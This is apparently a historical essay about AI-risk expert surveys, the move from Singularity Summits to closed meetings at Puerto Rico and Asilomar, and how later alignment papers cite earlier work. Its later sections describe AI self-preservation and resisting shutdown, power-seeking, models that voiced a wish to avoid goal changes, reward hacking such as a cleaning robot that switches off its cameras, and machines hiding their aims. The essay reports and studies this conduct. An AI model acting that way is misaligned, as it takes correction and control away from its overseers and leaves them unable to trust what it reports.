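Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed published researchers instead of conference audiences. In 2016 her team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21 per cent, replied. She repeated the survey in 2022 and expanded it in 2023 to people who had published in six conferences and journals. That year her team invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered.

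Her definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the median expert's date in an earlier round as 2061. The year by which respondents saw an even chance of this happening moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When the 2023 team asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, instead of every task, the date became 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

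Estimates of the chance of extinction, or of something similarly bad, moved much less. In 2023 the median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. News stories reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed that coverage.

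A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised the old objection again, arguing that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey, which only 15 per cent of those invited answered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation had mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey had finished it. Her best evidence was that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample, so people already worried about AI can't have produced the result. Those who ignored the invitation might still have given lower figures, but Grace's case is much stronger than one based on three reluctant replies.

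| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI conference, 2008 | Not given | Not given | – | 5% before 2100 (median) |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | 2040 (Turing test) | – |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | About 41% | 2050 | No single figure |
| Müller and Bostrom, pooled | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
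| Grace, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | At least 5% (median) |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10% (median) |

The larger surveys partly confirmed the early ones. Their dates, like the attendees', fall in the middle of the century or a little later, and a stricter definition should push a date back. On danger, the median of 5 per cent matches FHI's 2008 poll, though that poll counted only extinction before 2100. The pooled 18 per cent has less support. It is a mean, which a few high answers can pull up, unlike a median, so the two can't be compared directly. But the most-cited authors' mean of 8 per cent suggests that attendees had inflated the pooled one. The early polls correctly showed that many researchers took the danger seriously, but probably didn't accurately reflect how likely a typical researcher thought it was.

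Agreement between surveys doesn't make their forecasts accurate, and recent forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on the problems from one quarter of the year.

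Grace ran her survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though they may not want governments to impose a slowdown.

### Why the experts disagree

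A median also doesn't show how far apart individual researchers are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from zero (the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky). Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. He found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

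The experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Only 21 per cent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the later name for Omohundro's argument about basic drives, but 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who already worry about AI have more reason to read the arguments, so Field's result doesn't show that learning them makes people worry. But it does mean that an eminent researcher's low estimate may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than a rejection of them. Dreyfus had heard the case for superintelligence and rejected it, whereas most of Field's experts had never heard the name of one of its main arguments, 17 years after Omohundro published it.

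## The move from public summits to invitation-only meetings, 2012–2017

Like the pollsters, conference organisers turned from general audiences towards established researchers. In 2012 anyone could buy a ticket to the Singularity Summit, and reporters were welcome. In January 2015 the main meeting on AI risk had about 80 invited guests and no reporters. The Singularity Institute had stopped running a large conference, and a new body, the Future of Life Institute, had started a series of closed ones for different reasons.

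### Karnofsky's critique

People kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who did most of the assessment, wrote in a 2010 GiveWell blog post that AI carried enormous risks, thought it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", and said he would attend that year's Summit. But he did not think donating to the Institute was a good use of money. He published his full reasons on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*.

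The Institute hoped to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a superhuman machine. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone then switched the machine on. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed no test. He admitted that he had no "tight argument" for the figure.

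Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which makes the same calculation and then acts on the result. He saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop after the calculation and leave the decision to a person. Omohundro's paper on basic drives did not answer this objection, because Omohundro had defined an AI as a system that tries to achieve goals by acting in the world, which was the assumption Karnofsky disputed.

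Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator made a more practical objection. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act with as little human input as possible. He argued that tools would become agents because their users found that convenient. Karnofsky had already argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would ignore Friendliness theory too. That is a fair point about reckless people, but it does not address the administrator's example of a careful user who gives a program more autonomy after it proves reliable.

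Karnofsky's last main objection was that the Institute's scenario needed a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

Karnofsky's complaints about the Institute were just as damaging. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and on teaching rationality than on AI. The Summits had linked the Institute to famous speakers such as Thiel and Kurzweil, whom supporters cited as impressive endorsers, but Karnofsky had watched both men speak there and thought they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

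Karnofsky still did not dismiss the danger. He called reducing the risk of human extinction a "relatively high-potential cause" and suggested that donors set money aside for it until better organisations appeared. He treated the claim as respectable, though not yet the Institute.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique and agreed that its complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. He recalled that when he took over and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. Three years later Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, was still citing the critique as a guide to the old Institute's "obvious mistakes". Answering questions online as So8res, he promised "more engagement with the academic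 mainstream".

### Selling the Summit and the name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of the company, which taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. It planned to expand the Summit around its own subjects, which ranged from energy and medicine to entrepreneurship and design but did not include the danger from AI.

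In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years building a movement through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it could pay them, and summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a Friendly AI team.

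The newsletter was also an appeal for donations, so Muehlhauser had a reason to describe the past as a success. But the Institute did change its activities. In November 2012 Yudkowsky and three others spent a week on one mathematical problem, partly to find out what team size worked best, and thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers. Small workshops like this became routine. Paul Christiano, one of the four, was still developing the result in October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

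Karnofsky's critique may not have brought about the sale seven months later, although the new direction addressed his complaint that the staff's activities had little to do with their goals. Muehlhauser dated the Institute's main improvements from September 2011, before the critique, and Karnofsky had not named the Summit among the distractions. Jaan Tallinn had defended the Summit to Karnofsky the year before, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), as a place for discussing and spreading the ideas.

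The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. It said it did so because it had sold its previous brand. MIRI had also agreed with Singularity University to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

Respectability figured more directly in the choice of the new name. Researchers had told the Institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so Muehlhauser's staff looked for a name as general as those of university laboratories.

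*The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's post on LessWrong, welcomed the fact that the Institute had "managed to ditch two taboo words at once", apparently meaning "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". In its author's experience, software companies had avoided the second term since funding for AI collapsed in the early 1990s. The post gives one supporter's view of the benefit and isn't evidence of what the staff intended. The Institute itself said only that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened", not that the word had a bad reputation.

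The same author called the Summit the Institute's main publicity device and said that the "geek heroes" it gathered tacitly endorsed the Institute's seriousness, "if not its views", by attending. One commenter was delighted to see the Summit go because they had found it bizarre to give stage time to people who disagreed with the Institute. Another, who had read the board's minutes, reported that Kurzweil did not know he was on the Institute's board for most of the time he was listed as a member.

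### The Puerto Rico programme

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no media, to "facilitate candid and constructive discussions" (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). They also promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. They called this "Chatham House Rules", but the usual Chatham House Rule is looser, since it lets people repeat what they heard if they do not identify the speaker.

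Reporters at the Summits had mixed up Kurzweil's dates and compared the audience to a UFO convention, so a professor who wanted to think aloud about superintelligence had good reason to prefer a meeting without reporters. But the rule also makes the meeting harder to judge later. Slides from 13 of the 17 listed talks are public, but they don't show how listeners responded, and most published accounts come from the organisers or from people who later received grants from them.

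The first morning had one overview talk each on law, economics, the route to human-level AI, and AI's long-term future. Four three-hour sessions followed.

| Session | Speakers | Other panellists named |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
| Creating human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
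| "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

Only one session was about an intelligence explosion. The organisers asked the people discussing human-level AI that morning to save questions about machines' goals and ethics for that session. A researcher could therefore take part in most of the conference without saying anything about superintelligence.

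The closed meeting gave the danger one session in four and the rest to ordinary subjects. That was still a larger share than at the Summits, where fewer than one talk title in twenty mentioned the danger. Sessions and titles are different measures, but the gap is wide.

Yudkowsky, who had given most of the Summit talks with danger in their titles, was only a panellist, as was Vinge. Panellists made brief opening remarks and joined the discussion. Of the four people who gave full talks in the same session, Bostrom and Selman had university posts, but Tallinn, who was helping to fund the conference, and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, did not. Academic rank therefore explains only part of who got a full talk.

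Six of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee for the Puerto Rico meeting had taken part in the earlier argument, on one side or the other. Peter Norvig, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Max Tegmark had spoken at Singularity Summits, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired the AAAI panel that doubted the radical claims in 2009. The other members were Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi, Murray Shanahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Mustafa Suleyman. Norvig helped to issue the invitations. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute was on the committee.

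MIRI influenced the conference's documents more than its talks. Its staff compiled a technical research agenda for the conference, and the meeting's list of research priorities cited it extensively, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reported that Russell and Selman had become MIRI's research advisers by July. Karnofsky had asked for endorsements from impressive people, and two leading professors of computer science were much closer to what he wanted than Thiel and Kurzweil. The professors gave their endorsements after the Institute had stopped running the Summit, but machine perception had also improved in the meantime, and Selman attributed his colleagues' new interest to that improvement.

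Wendell Wallach, who had pointed out the absence of machine ethicists from the 2009 panel, was invited this time. On the Carnegie Council panel *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he recalled being one of the few guests from outside the AI community. He said that fields such as engineering ethics and the study of major accidents were either absent or had no real voice. He and Russell responded by planning workshops to bring people from these fields together, which the Future of Life Institute funded. On the same panel, Rossi described Puerto Rico as the start of a "plethora of initiatives". She admitted that AI researchers had at first expected somebody else to think about the effects of their work.

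### What the open letter asked people to sign

Six days after the conference ended, the organisers had more than 70 signatures on an open letter, reproduced in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

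The words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. The nearest equivalent is "potential pitfalls". The letter cites the AAAI panel as an earlier example of concern for AI's effects on society, but does not mention that the panel had been sceptical about loss of control. The attached list of research priorities contained more contentious material, including MIRI's agenda.

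The early signatories included Russell, Horvitz, Norvig, AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and all three founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Rees, Price and Tallinn also signed. Norvig's signature in 2015 is better evidence of his views than his place on a 2007 Summit programme, which showed only that he was willing to attend. But the text he signed made a much weaker claim than the ones Yudkowsky had defended on stage. People who expected no intelligence explosion could comfortably sign it, as could people who thought one would probably kill everyone.

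In *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, Ariel Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference but "essentially everyone had signed" by the end. Some guests may have changed their minds over a long weekend, but the mild wording and the fact that people had chosen to attend are enough to explain most of the signatures. Belfield (2020) reports in *Activism by the AI Community* that the number of signatures later passed 8,000, and treats the meeting as a landmark in AI researchers' political organising.

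Musk also announced a $10 million gift at the end of the conference. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and 37 shared $7 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had grown out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, also contributed money. A young researcher whose supervisor asked why the subject was worth studying could now point to a letter signed by the leaders of the field and to a source of funding.

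### Breaking the taboo

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described how the standard dismissal of AI risk had changed. Around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After well-known scientists and businessmen had spoken up, people told him that no real experts believed in it. He answered with a list of prominent AI researchers who took either extreme risk or a coming singularity seriously.

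The list has ten names besides Turing and Good, who were dead. Five of the ten had spoken at futurist conferences: Moravec at Extro, and Legg, Omohundro, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber at Singularity Summits. Alexander had shown that the experts existed, but half of them came from the milieu the dismissal targeted. Russell offered broader evidence, reporting that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the issue was very serious.

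Alexander denied that the field was split into believers and sceptics. He wrote that the sceptics kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and anyone demanding a ban on research was an idiot, but that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. His account reconciled the two sides partly by leaving out the claim that governments should restrict advanced AI.

Scott Alexander attended the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. The guests again came by invitation, and the organisers posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, described the event as, in part, a "coming-out party" for the field. The audience especially liked a talk that called for "breaking the taboo" around safety work. The speaker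 told of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety research from his professor and later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

Alexander thought the programme let guests tell their friends that they had come for topics other than superintelligence. By his account, the organisers offered several days on weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, then put "an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle". The schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, supports his description of the order. Economics filled most of Friday, superintelligence had Saturday afternoon, and law, policy and ethics followed on Sunday. The motive is his own guess, written partly as a joke, and the organisers may simply have thought all the topics important.

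Kurzweil, by then at Google, gave a talk on human-level AI in the same session as Hassabis and Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research. Yudkowsky and Drexler were on a panel about what could go wrong with general AI, at a workshop for grant recipients before the main conference. The organizers included people whom chemists or AI researchers had once kept at a distance, though not always in the main program.

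Researchers at the conference were also working on Omohundro's claim that a machine will resist being switched off. Alexander described a proposal to build machines that are uncertain about their own goals and treat rewards as evidence of what people want. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a machine is considering an action with an 80 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm.

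- If it disables its off switch and acts, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units.
- If it leaves the switch alone, and a person reliably turns it off in the harmful case, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 units.

The machine does better by its own standard if it keeps the switch, as long as the person judges correctly and the machine stays uncertain. Alexander reported that technical people at the conference thought the idea was possible but expected it to require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, from the ground up.

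### Choosing 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers tried to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. Before the conference, they condensed opinions from existing reports into a list of principles and surveyed the guests. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a revised list and wrote new principles and alternative versions of old ones. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported.

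The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five of its principles under "longer-term issues". The table matches all of the principles to the six claims.

| Claim | Treatment in the principles |
|---|---|
| A singularity will come by a forecastable date | No date. People should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on AI's abilities |
| An intelligence explosion is possible | Implied. Systems designed to improve themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures" |
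| Machines will resist shutdown and gather resources | Absent, although humans should choose whether to delegate decisions |
| A superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity | In separate pieces. AI's goals should match human values, and existential risks need planning |
| Nearer harms deserve study | Accepted at length, including privacy, unexplained court decisions, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons |
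| Governments should restrict advanced AI | Absent. Developers should cooperate on safety and talk to policymakers |

The principles went well beyond the 2015 open letter by naming superintelligence, self-improvement and existential risk. The AAAI panel had accepted these only as subjects for scepticism. But most of the principles were advice on what to do if a danger arose, so signers did not have to think the danger likely.

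Two signers interpreted the principle on upper limits to AI capabilities, which begins "There being no consensus", differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about unemployment and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

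### Was the agreement staged?

Alexander thought the conference had done a great job of creating "common knowledge that everyone agreed" on the value of alignment research, though he added that this was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Common knowledge means that people believe something, know that others believe it, and know that those others know this too. The postdoc and his professor each held the belief without knowing that the other did. Public applause would have let both speak openly, but it could also have persuaded doubters that they were alone.

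He was scathing about the principles, calling most of them "generic platitudes". Some guests rolled their eyes at the exercise, while others became emotionally invested, and he heard that a few tables did "everything short of come to blows". People rarely argue that heatedly in a staged debate, so his account is evidence that this one was not staged.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) made the more serious charge that the process was a way to set the agenda for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They also argued that it shut out the public and strengthened the industry's control over its own rules. They compared it with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which was led by publicly funded scientists. Paul Berg, the chief organiser of that conference, later warned that it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation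 once corporate scientists dominated a field. The 1975 guests also included a few journalists, but there were none at the Puerto Rico meeting.

Blue and Hogan made some factual mistakes. They gave the attendance as over 1,000, but the organisers' list has about 160 names. They named Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, as a conspicuous absentee, but she is on the list. Kate Crawford, another such critic, spoke on the panel about law. Their claim that the conference concentrated on existential risk also does not fit the programme. But several leading critics of AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are missing from the list, and people outside the room had no say in the principles.

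The organisers saw the meeting differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they described a "palpable sense of shared mission" and hoped that the principles would provide material for "vigorous discussion". One of them, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, told Gizmodo that they wanted a diverse group but also wanted to ground the process in AI developers' knowledge. He thus conceded part of Blue and Hogan's point, because the organisers had deliberately given developers a special place in the process.

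The 90 per cent voting rule is the best evidence that the agreement was real. If everyone on the list voted, 17 objectors could block a principle. The guests included LeCun and Andrew Ng of Baidu, whom journalists regularly quoted as sceptics about superintelligence. But the organisers had chosen the voters and written the first draft, and several guests held grants from them. The rule also favoured uncontroversial wording. The vote therefore shows that a group including well-known sceptics accepted safety research as legitimate. The organisers did not ask guests to vote on whether they expected a catastrophe, so the vote doesn't show how many did.

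Mild wording can also support stronger demands later. One principle was that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". As Blue and Hogan point out, the Future of Life Institute quoted it in a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In September 2025 the Institute went beyond what its guests at Asilomar had approved and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

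## What later reference lists show

In 2009 AAAI's panel was sceptical of the futurists' main claims. Six years later the society's *AI Magazine* printed the research priorities from the Puerto Rico meeting. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites Omohundro's 2007 Singularity Summit talk, although he had long since published a paper on the subject. It also cites Good, Vinge and Chalmers.

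The reference lists of two later landmark papers show whether alignment researchers kept using such sources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems that machine-learning engineers could start testing right away. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described this scheme as commonly cited. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that current training methods could produce machines with harmful goals. The count below uses a revised version that cites work up to 2024.

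### Eight references out of 428

The count sorts each reference by the place of publication, whoever wrote it and whatever it argues.

- The conference column holds talks at futurist conferences and papers in their proceedings. It includes the AGI conferences, although these were mainly for researchers.
- The second column holds reports, open letters and web pages from organisations concerned with AI risk, and forum or blog posts on the subject.
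- Philosophy covers journals of philosophy and ethics, and books that philosophers wrote or edited.
- Everything else goes in the last column, including preprints, AI companies' own pages, and reports from AAAI and Stanford.

| Paper | References | Futurist and AGI conferences | AI-risk organisations, forums and blogs | Philosophy | Computer science and other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 85 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 64 |
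| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 157 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 173 | 1 | 22 | 7 | 143 |

The conference column has eight of the 428 entries, or just under 2 per cent. A few placements are debatable, but the column is small under any reasonable rule. Adding Chalmers's paper, which grew out of a Summit talk, and two articles from the AGI researchers' own journal would bring the total to 11, still under 3 per cent. Of the eight entries, six come from AGI proceedings, one is Vinge's 1993 paper for the NASA symposium, and one is Omohundro's talk at a Singularity Summit.

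The second column shows a different trend. Ngo and colleagues cited 22 reports, posts and web pages from the AI-risk world, about one reference in eight. Several are posts on the Alignment Forum, and one is a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2016 for Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, the host of the first Summit. So alignment researchers were still willing to cite informal sources, mostly online ones, where an author can set out a full argument and readers can link to it.

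Only two works are in all three lists: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Neither came from a futurist conference. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is in the second and third lists, and Bostrom's 2012 paper on machine motivation is in the first and third. Those two lists also include Omohundro, one citing his talk and the other his paper. Good, Vinge and Chalmers are only in the first list, and Kurzweil is in none.

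Russell and colleagues made limited use of the older sources. They cited Good and Vinge on the problem of verifying a program that rewrites itself, and Chalmers on possible research into the intelligence explosion. They also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about such an explosion, but replaced the panel's doubts about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. This made the panel seem more open to the subject than it was.

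People from the conferences are easier to find in acknowledgements than in references. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, as well as Norvig and Legg, who had both spoken at Summits. One of the six authors, Paul Christiano, held a Future of Life Institute grant and had taken part in the Singularity Institute's week-long workshop in 2012. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Russell among its many authors, along with Tom Dietterich, who had played down the singularity in 2009. The last author listed is Mindermann, who wrote the deep-learning paper with Ngo and Chan. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Chalmers are not among the authors.

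### From drives to power-seeking

Omohundro's claim that machines will protect themselves and gather resources has lasted better than most, under a series of new names.

| Source | Term | Whom the authors credit |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | "Natural subgoal" | Omohundro's Summit talk and Bostrom |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | The "shutdown" issue | Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong |
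| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | "Power-seeking" | Bostrom, then Alexander Turner and colleagues |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | "Drives", then "instrumental convergence" | Omohundro, then Bostrom |

Ngo and colleagues attributed the core intuition to Bostrom's 2012 paper. They listed Omohundro's paper in their references but did not cite it in the main text, so any credit to him is in the endnotes. To illustrate the point, they quoted Russell's 2019 book, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", though Omohundro had already made the same point with his chess robot.

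The new term also came with new mathematics. Turner and his co-authors defined the power of a situation as the average value a machine could get from it across many possible goals. As an invented example, suppose a machine comes to a fork. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a choice of three. Each of the four outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1.

- The best of the four outcomes is on the right three times out of four, so for most sets of scores a perfect planner turns right.
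- The best score available averages 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the right-hand path has more power in roughly Turner's sense.

Omohundro had argued from what a rational agent would choose. Turner and his co-authors proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead towards situations with more power. Being switched off leaves a machine with only one outcome, so these strategies tend to avoid it. The theorem specifies which environments it covers and what "tend to" means, so a critic can check the proof line by line.

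But engineers do not choose a machine's goals at random. Burden and colleagues reported an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who compared designing AI to designing aeroplanes. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one window open, but nobody expects airliners to fly that way, because designers have strong reasons to close them all. AI designers may have equally strong reasons to avoid power-seeking machines. Burden and colleagues thought the evidence was unclear. They wrote that gradual progress would give engineers time to correct bad behaviour in weaker systems, but that a machine's ability to hide its aims might improve suddenly.

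Ngo and colleagues could also cite experiments, which Omohundro could not do at the 2007 Summit. In one, larger language models with more training from human feedback expressed more desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. In another, models trained to score highly in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. Both results support the claim, though neither shows that a machine would act this way outside a test.

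Another of Omohundro's worries, that a machine might raise its own score without doing its job, became "reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues replaced the chess robot with an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras. They did not cite Omohundro, but their references include Ring and Orseau's paper on the "delusion box", from the 2011 AGI conference.

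The sources cited for "alignment" changed too. In the 2015 priorities, Russell and colleagues put "aligning" in quotation marks and cited two MIRI reports on the difficulty of giving machines human values. Ngo and colleagues later used "alignment" in the title of their deep-learning paper, and cited Russell, the philosopher Iason Gabriel and the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks instead when defining the alignment problem.

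### A history without the conferences

Burden and colleagues wrote their history of the field for an academic book that Martin Rees co-edited. They divide it into three periods: speculation up to about 2000, formal reasoning about rational agents in the 2000s, and a broader and more experimental period after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning. They credit online communities and research centres with much of the discussion in the middle period. They do not mention the Singularity Summit or any other futurist conference, although all seven of the Institute's Summits took place in that period.

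Two works in their 82 notes came out of such meetings or the AGI series. The notes cite Omohundro's paper from the 2008 AGI proceedings and Vinge's essay from *Whole Earth Review* rather than the NASA symposium. A reader could follow both references without learning that either author had first given a talk. The notes don't cite Chalmers, whose paper was the most detailed academic treatment of the intelligence explosion.

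Burden and colleagues discuss Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute openly, so they had little reason to hide anything. They were tracing ideas, and would naturally cite the fullest written version of each. But they also present the subject as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline", and a ticketed event with inventors and life-extension enthusiasts on stage doesn't fit that account well. They call Rees's early scepticism about the singularity "perfectly reasonable" because nobody yet had a formal framework or observations to support such large claims. By that standard, the conferences came before the field proper, even though Omohundro's and Chalmers's arguments first reached an audience there.

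Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the field a different origin. Their paper, *AI Safety for Everyone*, treats AI safety as an extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers out of nearly 2,800. The most common risk in those papers was noisy or unusual data. The least common of their eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on machines that accept correction.

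This result depends partly on their method. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in a great deal of ordinary machine learning research. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the futurists' arguments are easiest to find. Their review is good evidence that the Summits had no influence on much of the research now called AI safety, but it can't show how much of the remaining research they did influence.

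### Maps of the wider literature

Larger studies show where safety researchers publish and whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

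Roytburg and Miller measured how far the two groups mix by building a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with each other if every collaborating author belongs to one of the two groups. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the divide may be less sharp than 83.1 per cent suggests.

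Collaboration between the groups also depends on a few people and papers. About 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the overall figure to 90.7 per cent. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with randomly shuffled networks and found that chance could not explain the separation. They studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. That caution also applies to the reference counts above.

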